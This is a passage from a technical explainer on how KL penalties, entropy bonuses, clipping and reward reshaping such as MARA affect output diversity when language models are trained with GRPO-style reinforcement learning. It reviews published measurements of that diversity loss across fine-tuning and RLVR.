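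The weight also corrects the direction of the KL. Differentiating $w\,k_3$ includes the derivative of $w$, which supplies the missing second term of the full gradient. On fresh samples $w$ equals 1, and the two terms add up to

$$k_3\,\nabla\log\pi + (1-r)\,\nabla\log\pi = -\log r\;\nabla\log\pi,$$

exactly what $k_1$ in the reward gives for a single choice. For "19", the pushes of −94.4 and +99 combine to +4.6. The DeepSeek report justifies the correction by stability. Without it, a token much rarer under the policy than under the reference gets an update of unbounded size, and the resulting noise degrades later samples. The corrected penalty still applies token by token, so it does not account for effects on later tokens.

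*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes an alternative that uses $k_3$ for the penalty's value and $k_2$ for its gradient. The resulting token-level gradient is correct on fresh samples but biased on reused ones. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), nearly every GRPO implementation still gets the penalty's gradient wrong. It recommends putting the KL in the reward until libraries adopt the weighted version.

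GRPO also changes the size of the reward relative to the penalty. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula, in which each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. This division does not apply to a KL term in the loss. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it doubles the reward's influence when $p$ is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. A KL coefficient of 0.04 then acts like 0.02 or 0.004, so the effective $\beta$ differs between prompts and changes as the model improves. The Dr. GRPO variant and the formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* both leave out the division.

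### Which recipes keep the KL penalty

Recent recipes differ on whether to use a KL penalty. The DeepSeek developers keep the term but vary its strength by domain, and they report that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. DAPO, an open recipe from 2025, drops the penalty. According to Shah and colleagues, DAPO's developers did this to let the model explore further and to save memory.

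Academic recipes from 2026 differ just as much. *DeepTool* trains a model to use tools while it reasons, *ReviewGuard* trains one to review scientific papers, and *Target Policy Optimization* proposes an alternative to GRPO.

| Recipe | KL coefficient | Reason or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepTool* | 0 | clipping limits how far the policy moves |
| *ReviewGuard* | 0.1 | prevents over-optimisation and keeps generation stable |
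| *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO baseline in controlled tests | 0.04 | limits drift from the policy that produced the batch |
| *Target Policy Optimization*, grade-school mathematics | 0.001 | used for both GRPO and the new method |

These reasons concern stability and over-optimisation rather than the variety of answers. The evidence on stability varies by setting. In *Target Policy Optimization*, when the only reward came at the end of a task, removing the penalty made GRPO's error rise during training. Shah and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ gave higher accuracy in ordinary mathematics training, and that no penalty at all worked best on a code-reasoning task. But a $\beta$ of 0.005 steadied training when the samples came from much older versions of the policy.

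The coefficient also means little unless we know what the penalty measures distance from. Some developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) works out the effect by applying the Gibbs formula repeatedly. If training reaches the optimum in each of $k$ rounds, and each round starts from the last one's result, the final policy is

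$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{k\,R(y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Ten rounds at $\beta = 0.04$ therefore lead to the same policy as one round at 0.004. In its experiments, the two approaches matched on the learned reward but resets did better on the true reward, so the equivalence does not capture everything about training. The 0.04 penalty in *Target Policy Optimization* is an extreme case, because it measures distance from the policy that generated the latest batch. It slows each step but does not limit how far the policy moves over a whole run.

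### Why the entropy bonus rewards implausible tokens

Suppose a model is certain of its next token and training moves 1% of the probability elsewhere. Moving it all to one sensible alternative raises the entropy to 0.056, while spreading it evenly over 100,000 other tokens raises the entropy to 0.171, about three times as much. The entropy bonus keeps growing as the distribution flattens. Entropy is 1.39 for an even choice among four sensible continuations and 11.5 for an even choice among 100,000 tokens.

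Jiang and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy coefficient of 0.005. By step 40, the probabilities for the first token of an answer were nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and the answers had become largely meaningless. A coefficient of 0.001 did not cause this. Jiang and colleagues suggest that errors also compound, since one implausible token makes the model less certain about the next. They cite Cui and colleagues (2025), who similarly found that small coefficients brought little benefit and larger ones made entropy explode.

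With an entropy bonus and no KL penalty, the optimal policy gives every correct output the same probability. If the checker reads only the final answer, a page of random tokens that ends in the right number scores the same as a clear proof, and there are far more such pages than clear proofs. A policy that reached this optimum would have full support and high entropy, but it would almost always write nonsense.

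Jiang and colleagues' remedy, SIREN, measures entropy only at the steps where the model is least certain, and only over the most likely tokens at those steps. It penalises the squared difference between this entropy and its starting value, rather than maximising the entropy. On five mathematics benchmarks, the accuracy of the majority answer averaged 54.6% with SIREN, 49.2% with a plain entropy bonus and 48.7% without a bonus.

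However, restricting the bonus to likely tokens removes the infinite slope that kept probabilities above zero in the full-support theorem. If the likely set covers 90% of the probability and "13" already has 99.6%, the set contains only "13". Its entropy is zero however the remaining 0.4% is divided among the other answers, so the bonus cannot raise the probability of "19".

### How entropy falls as reward rises

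Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, derive how entropy responds to a change in the logits. For a small change $\Delta z$, their formula implies

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_\pi\big(\log\pi(y),\,\Delta z(y)\big).$$

Entropy therefore falls when training raises the logits of outputs that are already likely. In the earlier three-response example, the first exact step gave the largest increase to the runner-up, which already had a probability of 0.7. The formula predicts that entropy falls by 0.0272, and it actually falls by 0.0269. If training favoured unlikely outputs instead, the covariance would be negative and entropy would rise.

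According to Chen and colleagues, Cui and colleagues also found a predictable relation between a model's entropy $H$ and its performance $R$,

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where they fit the constants $a$ and $b$ to the data. If $a$ is positive, performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of $b-a$ when entropy reaches zero. On this reading, a model pays for better performance with entropy and stops improving once it has none left. Chen and colleagues also cite a result by Shen that the size of the reward gradient is at most $2H$ when training does not control entropy, so learning slows as entropy runs out.

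Entropy can fall as reward rises even in a run that keeps every correct mode, because removing only wrong answers can lower entropy, as it does on the prime-number prompt. The fitted curve therefore does not show that a model must give up correct answers to improve. The curve also need not hold when developers intervene. Jiang and colleagues report that SIREN keeps entropy high early in training, lets it fall gradually, and reaches higher accuracy than training without a bonus.

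### What Entropy Regularizing Activation bounds

Kang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Regularizing Activation*, propose a way to keep entropy above a chosen minimum without adding a bonus to the objective. For robot control and image classification, their method (ERA) passes the network's outputs through an extra function that limits how concentrated the final distribution can be, so the minimum applies to the distribution the network uses.

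A minimum entropy at every token would not suit language, because most tokens are nearly certain given the ones before them. For language models, Kang and colleagues therefore modify only the update, not the sampling policy. They average the entropy of the most uncertain 20% of tokens in a response. If this average falls below a lower threshold, they multiply the logits by a constant $k > 1$ when updating on tokens with a positive advantage, and divide the advantage $A$ by $k$. If it rises above an upper threshold, they do the reverse.

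Multiplying the logits by $k$ sharpens the distribution, but the update raises entropy. Let $\pi'$ be the sharpened policy. A sampled token's own logit changes in proportion to $A(1-\pi')$, and every other token's logit changes in proportion to $-A\pi'$. Averaged over samples from the real policy, with the same advantage for each token, the push on any logit is $A(\pi-\pi')$. Suppose the policy gives "13" a probability of 0.8 and "19" a probability of 0.2, and $k = 2$. The sharpened probabilities are 0.941 and 0.059, so the update pushes "13" down by 0.141$A$ and "19" up by the same amount. If the logits were not multiplied, the average push on each would be zero.

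Kang and colleagues state that "under reasonable assumptions" this keeps the policy's entropy above a fixed constant. The model still samples from its original distribution, so nothing in the architecture enforces that minimum. The bound depends on how training responds to the altered updates. The correction is also weaker after a collapse. If "13" has a probability of 0.996 and "19" has the remaining 0.004, the push on "19" is only about 0.004$A$.

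Even a guaranteed minimum entropy would not protect modes. Kang and colleagues define entropy as an average over tokens, responses and prompts, so it can fall well below the minimum on some prompts if it is higher on others. An average of 0.1 nats per token also adds up to 100 nats over a 1,000-token response, enough for about $e^{100}$ different wordings of a single method. Their main evidence is improved accuracy over GRPO alone, with gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B of 9.0% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and 37.4% on the 2025 one.

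### Clipping changes entropy without changing the objective

PPO, the algorithm on which GRPO builds, limits how much a batch of samples can change the policy. It compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the batch, and uses the objective

$$\min\!\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

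With the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a token's reward gradient becomes zero once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2 if its advantage is positive, or once $\rho$ falls below 0.8 if its advantage is negative. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) shows in its derivation that the KL term in GRPO's loss has a separate gradient, which clipping does not remove.

The upper limit mainly restrains rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 stops being pushed up once it reaches 0.012, so a rare but useful token gains little from each batch. A token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. DAPO raises the upper limit so that rare tokens can gain more, a change known as clip-higher.

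Chen and colleagues find that an update's effect on entropy depends on both the advantage and how likely the token already is. The threshold between likely and unlikely tokens is typically where $-\log\pi(y)$ equals the current entropy.

| Update | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | entropy rises | entropy falls |

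They tested this by clipping updates in one of the four cases at a time, and the results matched the predicted directions. They then made the clipping limits depend on the token's probability. Entropy rose steadily when they loosened the upper limit for unlikely tokens and tightened it for likely ones. The same change to the lower limit made entropy fall, because training could then reduce the probabilities of unlikely tokens further.

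A developer can therefore raise or lower entropy without changing $\beta$ or $c$. Clipping does this by altering the path of training, but it does not move the point where the exact gradient is zero. On a fresh batch, $\rho$ equals 1 for every token, so clipping is inactive. For the same reason, clip-higher has no effect when developers take only one step per batch.

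## Measured diversity loss with and without regularisation

The penalty, the path of training and details such as clipping affect how much diversity a model loses, so we have to measure this on trained models. Researchers use several measures, which can give conflicting results for the same model.

### What the measures count

*Token entropy* is the entropy of a model's next-token distribution, averaged over the tokens it writes. It takes little compute to track, but a choice between two synonyms adds to it in the same way as a choice between two methods.

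*Embedding-based diversity* is meant to capture differences in meaning. Researchers sample several answers to one prompt, convert each into a vector with a model that places texts of similar meaning close together, and average the distance between pairs. The *Vendi score* turns the same comparisons into an effective number of different answers. Take the matrix of similarities between $K$ answers, divide it by $K$, and call its eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$. The score is

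$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big),$$

which is 1 if all the answers are identical and $K$ if no two have anything in common.

Simpler measures, which count distinct word sequences, can rise while embedding distance falls. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared short stories from a base model with those from a reasoning model built from it. The word-sequence measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The reasoning model's stories used more varied wording but were more alike in content.

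Token entropy can also be a misleading measure of diversity. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through small graphs in which each route passes through one category, such as birds or fruit. They measured *semantic diversity* by counting how many categories appeared across 64 answers. Adding a reward for diversity clearly raised this count, but token entropy did not separate the models trained with the reward from those trained without it. On science questions, their self-distilled models had higher token entropy than GRPO models but gained less from repeated sampling.

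They call this gain *functional diversity* and measure it by how steeply pass@k rises with $k$. To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers usually draw $M$ samples, where $M$ is at least $k$, and count the number $c$ that are correct. The estimate is

$$1-\binom{M-c}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k},$$

the chance that $k$ of those samples, picked at random, include a correct one.

Pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve within $k$ attempts, and a model can solve a problem without varying its answers. The policy that always answers "13" has a pass@k of 1 for every $k$. Variety matters when the model is unsure. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and the trained model always solves one but solves the other only once in 10,000 attempts. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, but average pass@64 falls from 99.9% to about 50%.

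Guessing can also inflate pass@k. The science questions that Nicolicioiu and colleagues used are multiple choice, and if each has four options, random guessing would achieve a pass@16 of 99%. A model's pass@16 can therefore fall when its wrong answers become more consistent, even if it can still reach the right answer in every way it could before.

None of these measures detects loss of support. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that with an astronomically large $k$, even sampling tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. In the example with two problems, the trained model's pass@k climbs back above 99.9% at 100,000 samples. If a correct output exists, full support guarantees that pass@k approaches 1 as $k$ grows without limit, but it does not guarantee a high pass@k at $k = 64$.

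Sampling settings can reduce an answer's probability to zero when the model itself does not. Yue et al. and Karouzos et al. both sample at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p truncation at 0.95. If "13" and "19" are single tokens and "13" is four times as likely as "19", this temperature makes it about ten times as likely. If "13" has a probability of 0.996, truncation removes all other answers.

These measures cannot contradict the full-support theorem, because an answer missing from 1,024 samples probably has a probability below about 0.3% but need not have a probability of zero. They can help test the practical claim that a penalty preserves variety a user would notice, but only if researchers train with a penalty, and preferably also without one.

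### RLHF against supervised fine-tuning

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) examines how each stage of RLHF (supervised fine-tuning on example answers, reward model training and reinforcement learning) affects the diversity of a model's outputs and its performance on unfamiliar inputs. In slides about the work, Kirk and Mediratta list three diversity measures: distinct word sequences, embedding distance, and whether a classifier labels two answers as contradictory. They apply these both to several answers to the same prompt and to answers to different prompts, since a model may answer every question in the same style. The models trained with RLHF generalised better than the supervised fine-tuned models, but their outputs were less diverse.

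RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, so this loss probably occurred with one in place. That counts against the idea that a penalty is enough to preserve diversity. A comparison between stages cannot show how much more diversity the models would have lost without the penalty.

A comparison that uses the fine-tuned model as its baseline cannot reveal any variety that fine-tuning itself removed, so it cannot show that supervised fine-tuning is harmless, although people sometimes read these results that way. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state that RLHF and DPO reduce diversity and that this does not occur in fine-tuned models, citing Kirk and colleagues among others. They illustrate the problem with three responses to a request for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a family member, all of which name the doctor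 Amelia.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measures diversity after each step of a controlled pipeline. It measures the diversity of next-token predictions separately from that of complete outputs, and reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. The step that appears to reduce diversity most can therefore depend on which measure is used.

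### Pass@k before and after RLVR

Yue and colleagues compared base models with the same models after RLVR training. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, mostly trained with GRPO on right-or-wrong rewards. They measured pass@$k$, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models scored higher when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at $k = 128$. Within a single training run, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

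Yue and colleagues did not design their study to test regularisation. They describe the KL term as optional, and only some of the recipes they compare include it. A model trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, had one of the largest leads over the base model at small k, but the base model still overtook it at larger k. They also compared six algorithms and found only small differences in how far each fell short of the base model's pass@256. These results show that diversity can fall without a KL penalty, but not how much of it a penalty would have preserved.

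Guessing does not explain most of the base model's successes on hard problems, though the samples are small. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On grade-school mathematics, the base model produced at least one valid argument for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, the base model did so for five of the six problems the researchers could judge, and the trained model for four of six.

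*BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), itself a study of RLVR, reviews several replies to Yue and colleagues. In one, Wen and colleagues counted a solution only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. They found that RLVR improved the reasoning, with mixed results for mathematics as $k$ increased. Another, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), disputes that a lower pass@k implies less varied reasoning. It attributes the fall to continued training on problems the model already solves, and proposes giving more weight to those it rarely solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning with a suitable curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

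Pass@k does not always fall after reinforcement learning. *PRISM* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) measured pass@64 before and after reinforcement learning, starting from a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. It rose on both sets of competition mathematics and fell by 0.8 to 2.4 points in all four comparisons on code. The size of the change depended heavily on sampling temperature. On the AMC 2023 competition, reinforcement learning raised pass@64 from 65% to 92.5% at a temperature of 0.3, but only from 85% to 87.5% at 0.7. Raising the temperature without reinforcement learning therefore achieved most of the gain. These results do not directly conflict with those of Yue and colleagues, because the starting model had already been fine-tuned and $k$ was smaller than some of the values at which base models overtook their trained versions.

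### Three routes from the same base model

Karouzos and colleagues traced where diversity is lost in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint from every training stage. They compared 13 models with 7 billion parameters each on 15 tasks, sampling 16 answers to each prompt. Three training routes start from the same base model. The Think models learned to write out their reasoning from about 2.3 million examples by two teacher models, while the Instruct models learned from a broader mix of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

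The table gives the change in embedding-based diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO, with its implicit KL penalty | Reinforcement learning, no KL penalty | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Most of the diversity loss happened before reinforcement learning began. Across all tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. On grade-school mathematics it ended at 1.3, so 16 samples contained little more variety than one. The stage at which diversity fell also depended on the training data. DPO reduced diversity only a little in the Think models, which were already less diverse, and much more in the Instruct models.

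Reinforcement learning had some large effects that the averages don't show. On grade-school mathematics, the final stage of the Instruct route removed 37% of the base model's diversity, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the reward concentrating probability on one dominant strategy. Among the RL-Zero models, those rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

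Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the KL penalty let the Think model recover some variety in its last stage, and may be needed to raise the final level. Their comparison does not establish this, because none of the reinforcement-learning runs included the penalty. The RL-Zero models also learned much less. They answered 50% to 61% of the grade-school problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Some of their diversity may have survived because they had changed less. But the runs show that a model can go through reinforcement learning without the penalty and keep nearly all of its measured diversity.

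### Runs that collapsed with a penalty in place

Huang, Xu and Li trained models with GRPO, its variants DAPO and GSPO, GRPO with a KL penalty, and GRPO with a Jensen–Shannon penalty. They define "collapse" as a sudden fall in test accuracy late in training. All five methods eventually collapsed on AIME 2026, in both the Qwen and Phi model families.

A fall in accuracy is not the same as a loss of diversity, so they looked for a link between the two. When they prompted models to use particular solution methods, they found that some methods had become harder to elicit. They also tracked an index of how similar the sampled answers are as training signals. If $v_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of sample $i$ with respect to the logits, the index is

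$$\frac{\big\|\sum_i v_i\big\|^2}{\sum_i \|v_i\|^2}.$$

The index is 1 when the samples push the logits in unrelated directions, and 16, the number of samples, when they all push in the same direction by the same amount. Huang, Xu and Li set an alarm threshold of 1.013, three standard deviations above the usual value for models before RLVR. In a GRPO run, the index crossed this threshold early, then surged shortly before accuracy fell. The early crossing indicates that something has changed, but it can't be used to predict when the collapse will come.

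The next table shows the reported accuracy for GRPO with and without the two penalties, as a percentage averaged over four samples. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions. In each cell, the first figure is for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the second is for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.3 / 40.0 | 9.2 / 43.3 | 69.6 / 81.6 | 33.4 / 38.9 |
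| GRPO with KL | 13.3 / 40.0 | 9.2 / 43.3 | 71.8 / 82.2 | 31.6 / 42.3 |
| GRPO with Jensen–Shannon | 6.4 / 43.3 | 10.0 / 40.0 | 71.4 / 81.8 | 28.5 / 44.8 |

The KL penalty made no difference to any of the four AIME figures. This would be unsurprising if the penalty was very weak, but the main text does not give the weight of either penalty. According to the paper's theorem on penalties, collapse depends on the ratio of the reward gap to $\beta$. Testing this would require runs at several values of $\beta$, which would also show whether a stronger penalty delays the fall or only slows learning.

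The Gibbs optimum for the training prompts cannot explain this collapse, just as it cannot explain drops in pass@k below the base model. The collapse must come from the training run, the limits of the model, or a failure to generalise to the test problems. The runs are still good evidence against the practical claim, because the penalties did not keep training healthy.

The one-or-two experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues and the graph experiments by Nicolicioiu and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. Nicolicioiu and colleagues used a KL penalty in all their graph runs, but GRPO still had relatively low semantic diversity until they added a reward for variety.

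Measured diversity can fall for at least three reasons: the reference policy is narrow, training removes wrong answers, or training concentrates probability on some of the correct answers. A KL penalty affects each differently.

### A penalty towards a narrow reference

The reference model has often already been fine-tuned. If fine-tuning removed most of the variety in its outputs, a KL penalty protects what is left and makes the lost variety harder to restore.

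Suppose a method had a probability of 0.2 in the base model and fine-tuning reduced it to 0.001. If the fine-tuned model is the reference, a policy that restores the method to 0.2 and scales everything else down has a KL divergence of 0.88. At $\beta = 0.1$, this lowers its score by 0.088. If all the methods are equally good, restoring this one doesn't increase the reward, so the optimum leaves its probability at 0.001. A larger $\beta$ would only increase the penalty for restoring it.

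The Olmo results show how large this effect could be. The Think models had lost 62% of the base model's diversity by the end of fine-tuning, so a later KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model would preserve only the remaining 38%.

Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, show that fine-tuning can make a model less varied even without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tic-tac-toe and three variants, games simple enough for a program to find every optimal move. When the training data gave one optimal move for each position, the model's play became much less varied, and if it also wrote out its reasoning, it played almost deterministically even where several moves were equally good. Data that listed all the optimal moves preserved far more variety. The total number of training examples was the same, so the loss came from what the examples contained.

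Fine-tuning can also restore variety. The Instruct models started from the narrowed Think model, and training on broader data recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on several different correct solutions to each problem and added random noise to parts of the input so that the model would learn to vary its answers. After reinforcement learning, this model had a higher pass@64 than the conventionally fine-tuned one in all eight comparisons. Before reinforcement learning, it was slightly behind in two comparisons according to their figures, although they describe it as ahead in every one. They also kept adding noise during reinforcement learning, so the starting point was not the only difference between the two models.

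### Fewer wrong answers

Removing wrong answers can lower embedding-based diversity as well as entropy, even if the model keeps every correct answer. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, the average distance between two right answers is 0.1, and the average distance between any other pair is 0.5. If training removes every wrong answer and leaves the right ones as they were, the average distance over all pairs falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

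Sha and colleagues handle this by comparing a model's entropy with the highest entropy possible at the same accuracy, which they call the iso-accuracy entropy ceiling. For a prompt with $m$ correct outputs out of $n$, and a policy that is correct with probability $a$, this maximum is

$$-a\log a-(1-a)\log(1-a)+a\log m+(1-a)\log(n-m).$$

A policy reaches the entropy ceiling for its accuracy by spreading probability evenly among the correct outputs and evenly among the wrong ones. On the prime-number prompt, the ceiling falls by only 0.22, from 1.61 at 80% accuracy to 1.39 at 100%. The filtered model has an entropy of 1.21, just below the ceiling, because it keeps the reference's uneven proportions. The policy that always outputs "13" has an entropy of zero, and better accuracy accounts for very little of that loss.

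In the board games, fine-tuning removed more entropy than the gain in accuracy required. This excess was much of the total loss, and the loss often came early, before the model played well. The entropy ceiling is useful here because there are few legal moves and a program can check each one. For free text, the ceiling would be far too high to be useful, because it is calculated by giving every garbled string that passes the checker as much probability as a clear answer.

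Asking the model to reason before moving also reduced variety, but it improved accuracy substantially only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Entropy was lower with written reasoning in 21 of 24 comparisons, and in the other three the model was already nearly deterministic. Sha and colleagues suggest that reasoning amplifies slight preferences between equally good moves. But when Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning, the variety of the final answers did not recover, and accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on tasks with checkable answers. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights, though they did not measure the variety of the reasoning itself.

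Saha and colleagues studied mazes, where mistakes are also easy to identify. They trained 3- and 8-billion-parameter models on 30,000 solved mazes, then applied RLVR on 12,000 more. The models became better at following the rules and backtracking, even as their policies became more concentrated. Saha and colleagues conjecture that RLVR helps a model find solutions in fewer attempts by making its steps valid more often, while the concentration separately reduces the variety of its attempts.

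The theory predicts this removal of wrong answers, and a KL penalty only limits it.

### Concentration among correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues calculated embedding-based diversity over all 16 answers and again over only the correct ones. They then calculated how much of the overall fall in diversity remained among the correct answers.

| Task | Share of the fall that remains among correct answers |
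|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python problems (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On most of these tasks, removing mistakes explains only part of the loss of diversity. On grade-school mathematics, the base model's correct answers had a Vendi score of 1.7, while those of the Think and Instruct models scored between 1.3 and 1.6. The true gap is probably larger, because the base model had only about 8.5 correct answers per prompt and the others had about 15, and a larger sample tends to raise the score. However, these figures cover all of training, and fine-tuning caused most of the total loss, so they are weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning in particular.

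Karouzos and colleagues also connect this narrowing to majority voting, in which the most common of several final answers is chosen. On grade-school mathematics, voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy by 24% and the Think model's by 0.4%. Much of this difference arises because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison is between two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The one whose correct answers were twice as diverse gained 15% from voting, and the other gained 7%. But voting counts only final answers, so two correct solutions by different methods help no more than two by the same method. The more diverse model may have gained more because its wrong answers were also more scattered, so the right answer needed fewer votes to win.

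Saha and colleagues provide more direct evidence about RLVR. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME problems from a range of strong models, split them into steps, and merged steps with the same meaning to form a tree for each problem, with branches where the solutions diverge. They then measured a model's preferences between two continuations of the same text, both before and after RLVR. All the continuations came from solutions with the right final answer, so the removal of wrong final answers cannot explain a change in these preferences.

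After RLVR, models had stronger preferences among continuations in nearly every case, whether the continuations differed in mathematical content or only in notation or phrasing. When Saha and colleagues sampled new continuations directly, the RLVR models also produced fewer distinct ones. One of the models they studied, DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model, was trained without a KL penalty, so its results show what RLVR can do without one.

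The preference measure used by Saha and colleagues indicates the direction of the change much better than its size. It scores each continuation by its average log-probability per token, then converts the scores of two continuations into probabilities. Suppose two 100-token continuations average −0.3 and −0.5. The measure gives the first a probability of only 55%, although the model is $e^{20}$ (about 500 million) times as likely to produce that exact wording as the second. Saha and colleagues describe the measure as a proxy and note that it does not cover all possible continuations.

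The filtered model also favours steps that more often lead to a correct answer, so a model can develop stronger preferences between steps without moving away from the Gibbs optimum. Even in a tree built only from correct solutions, some of the concentration at the branches could come from avoiding later mistakes. To distinguish this effect from a move away from the optimum, researchers would have to estimate the success rate after each step and check whether preferences had shifted by more than those rates predict.

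## Objectives that ask for diversity directly

When several right answers earn the same reward, a KL penalty can at best preserve the reference's proportions among them, and training often makes those proportions more uneven. Some recent proposals therefore change what the policy is trained to match. Depending on the proposal, the goal is equal probability for all good answers, the reference's own proportions, or only a reasonable chance of producing a best answer.

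### Raising the reward for rare good answers

Since a single value of $\beta$ generally cannot balance many good outputs at once, GX-Chen and colleagues keep $\beta$ fixed and adjust the rewards. In their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the developer sets a threshold $\tau$, and every output with a reward of at least $\tau$ counts as good. One good output $z$, usually the one most likely under the reference, acts as an anchor. The new reward is

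$$\bar R(y) = \begin{cases} R(y) & \text{if } R(y) < \tau,\\ R(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_0(z) - \log\pi_0(y)\big) & \text{if } R(y) \ge \tau. \end{cases}$$

A good output thus earns more the rarer it is under the reference. Putting this reward into the Gibbs formula cancels the output's own reference probability:

$$\pi_0(y)\exp\!\big(\bar R(y)/\beta\big) = \pi_0(z)\exp\!\big(R(z)/\beta\big) \quad\text{whenever } R(y)\ge\tau.$$

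The right-hand side is the same for every good output, so all good outputs are equally likely at the optimum. On the prime-number prompt with $\beta = 0.5$ and "13" as the anchor, the reward for "19" rises from 1 to 1.69. At the optimum, each of the four correct answers has probability 0.246, and "15" has probability 0.017.

MARA also removes the effect of small differences in a learned reward, provided they lie above the threshold. At $\beta = 0.001$, the ordinary optimum effectively never produces a summary that scores 0.80 if an equally likely one scores 0.90. MARA's optimum produces both equally often if the threshold is 0.75, but still effectively never produces the lower-scoring one if the threshold is 0.85. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest a fixed threshold when the developer knows the range of the reward, and otherwise an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch.

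GX-Chen and colleagues' proof covers only the reverse KL penalty, although they also use MARA with forward KL. Under forward KL, changing only the reward overcorrects. For example, if the only two outputs are both right and the reference splits 99 to 1 between them, the forward-KL formula gives the rarer one about 79%. They also describe a second implementation, which gives each good output both the anchor's reward and the anchor's reference probability. Under reverse KL, this is equivalent to changing only the reward. Under forward KL, it would give the two outputs in the example equal probability.

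### Equal strings are not equal modes

MARA gives "13" and "thirteen" a quarter of the probability each, so the mode they share gets half. A method with many possible write-ups would likewise get more probability than one with few.

The problem is worse for long answers. Once we combine the new reward with the KL penalty, the training signal for a good output is

$$R(z) + \beta\log\pi_0(z) - \beta\log\pi(y).$$

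The reference probability of $y$ no longer appears, so MARA is an entropy bonus among good outputs, with the same tendency to favour garbled pages that happen to end in the right number. Training may never sample such pages, but it will sample answers of different lengths, and longer ones usually have lower probabilities. Suppose a 200-token solution has a log-probability of −100 under the reference and a 400-token solution −200. At $\beta = 0.01$, the longer one gets an extra reward of 1, as large as the gap between a right answer and a wrong one. A threshold on a reward model that also scores clarity would protect against this better than a checker does.

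MARA also does not change how the gradient works. On the first step for the prime-number prompt at $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient is 0.063 for the logit of "13" and 0.030 for the logit of "19", so the gap between them still widens, though more slowly than without MARA. Once a policy has collapsed, the rarity of other answers also remains as much of a problem as before. When the policy gives "13" with probability 0.996 and "19" with probability 0.001, MARA raises the advantage of a sampled "19" over "13" from $5.5\beta$ to $6.9\beta$, but most batches still contain no "19", so the policy learns nothing about it from them.

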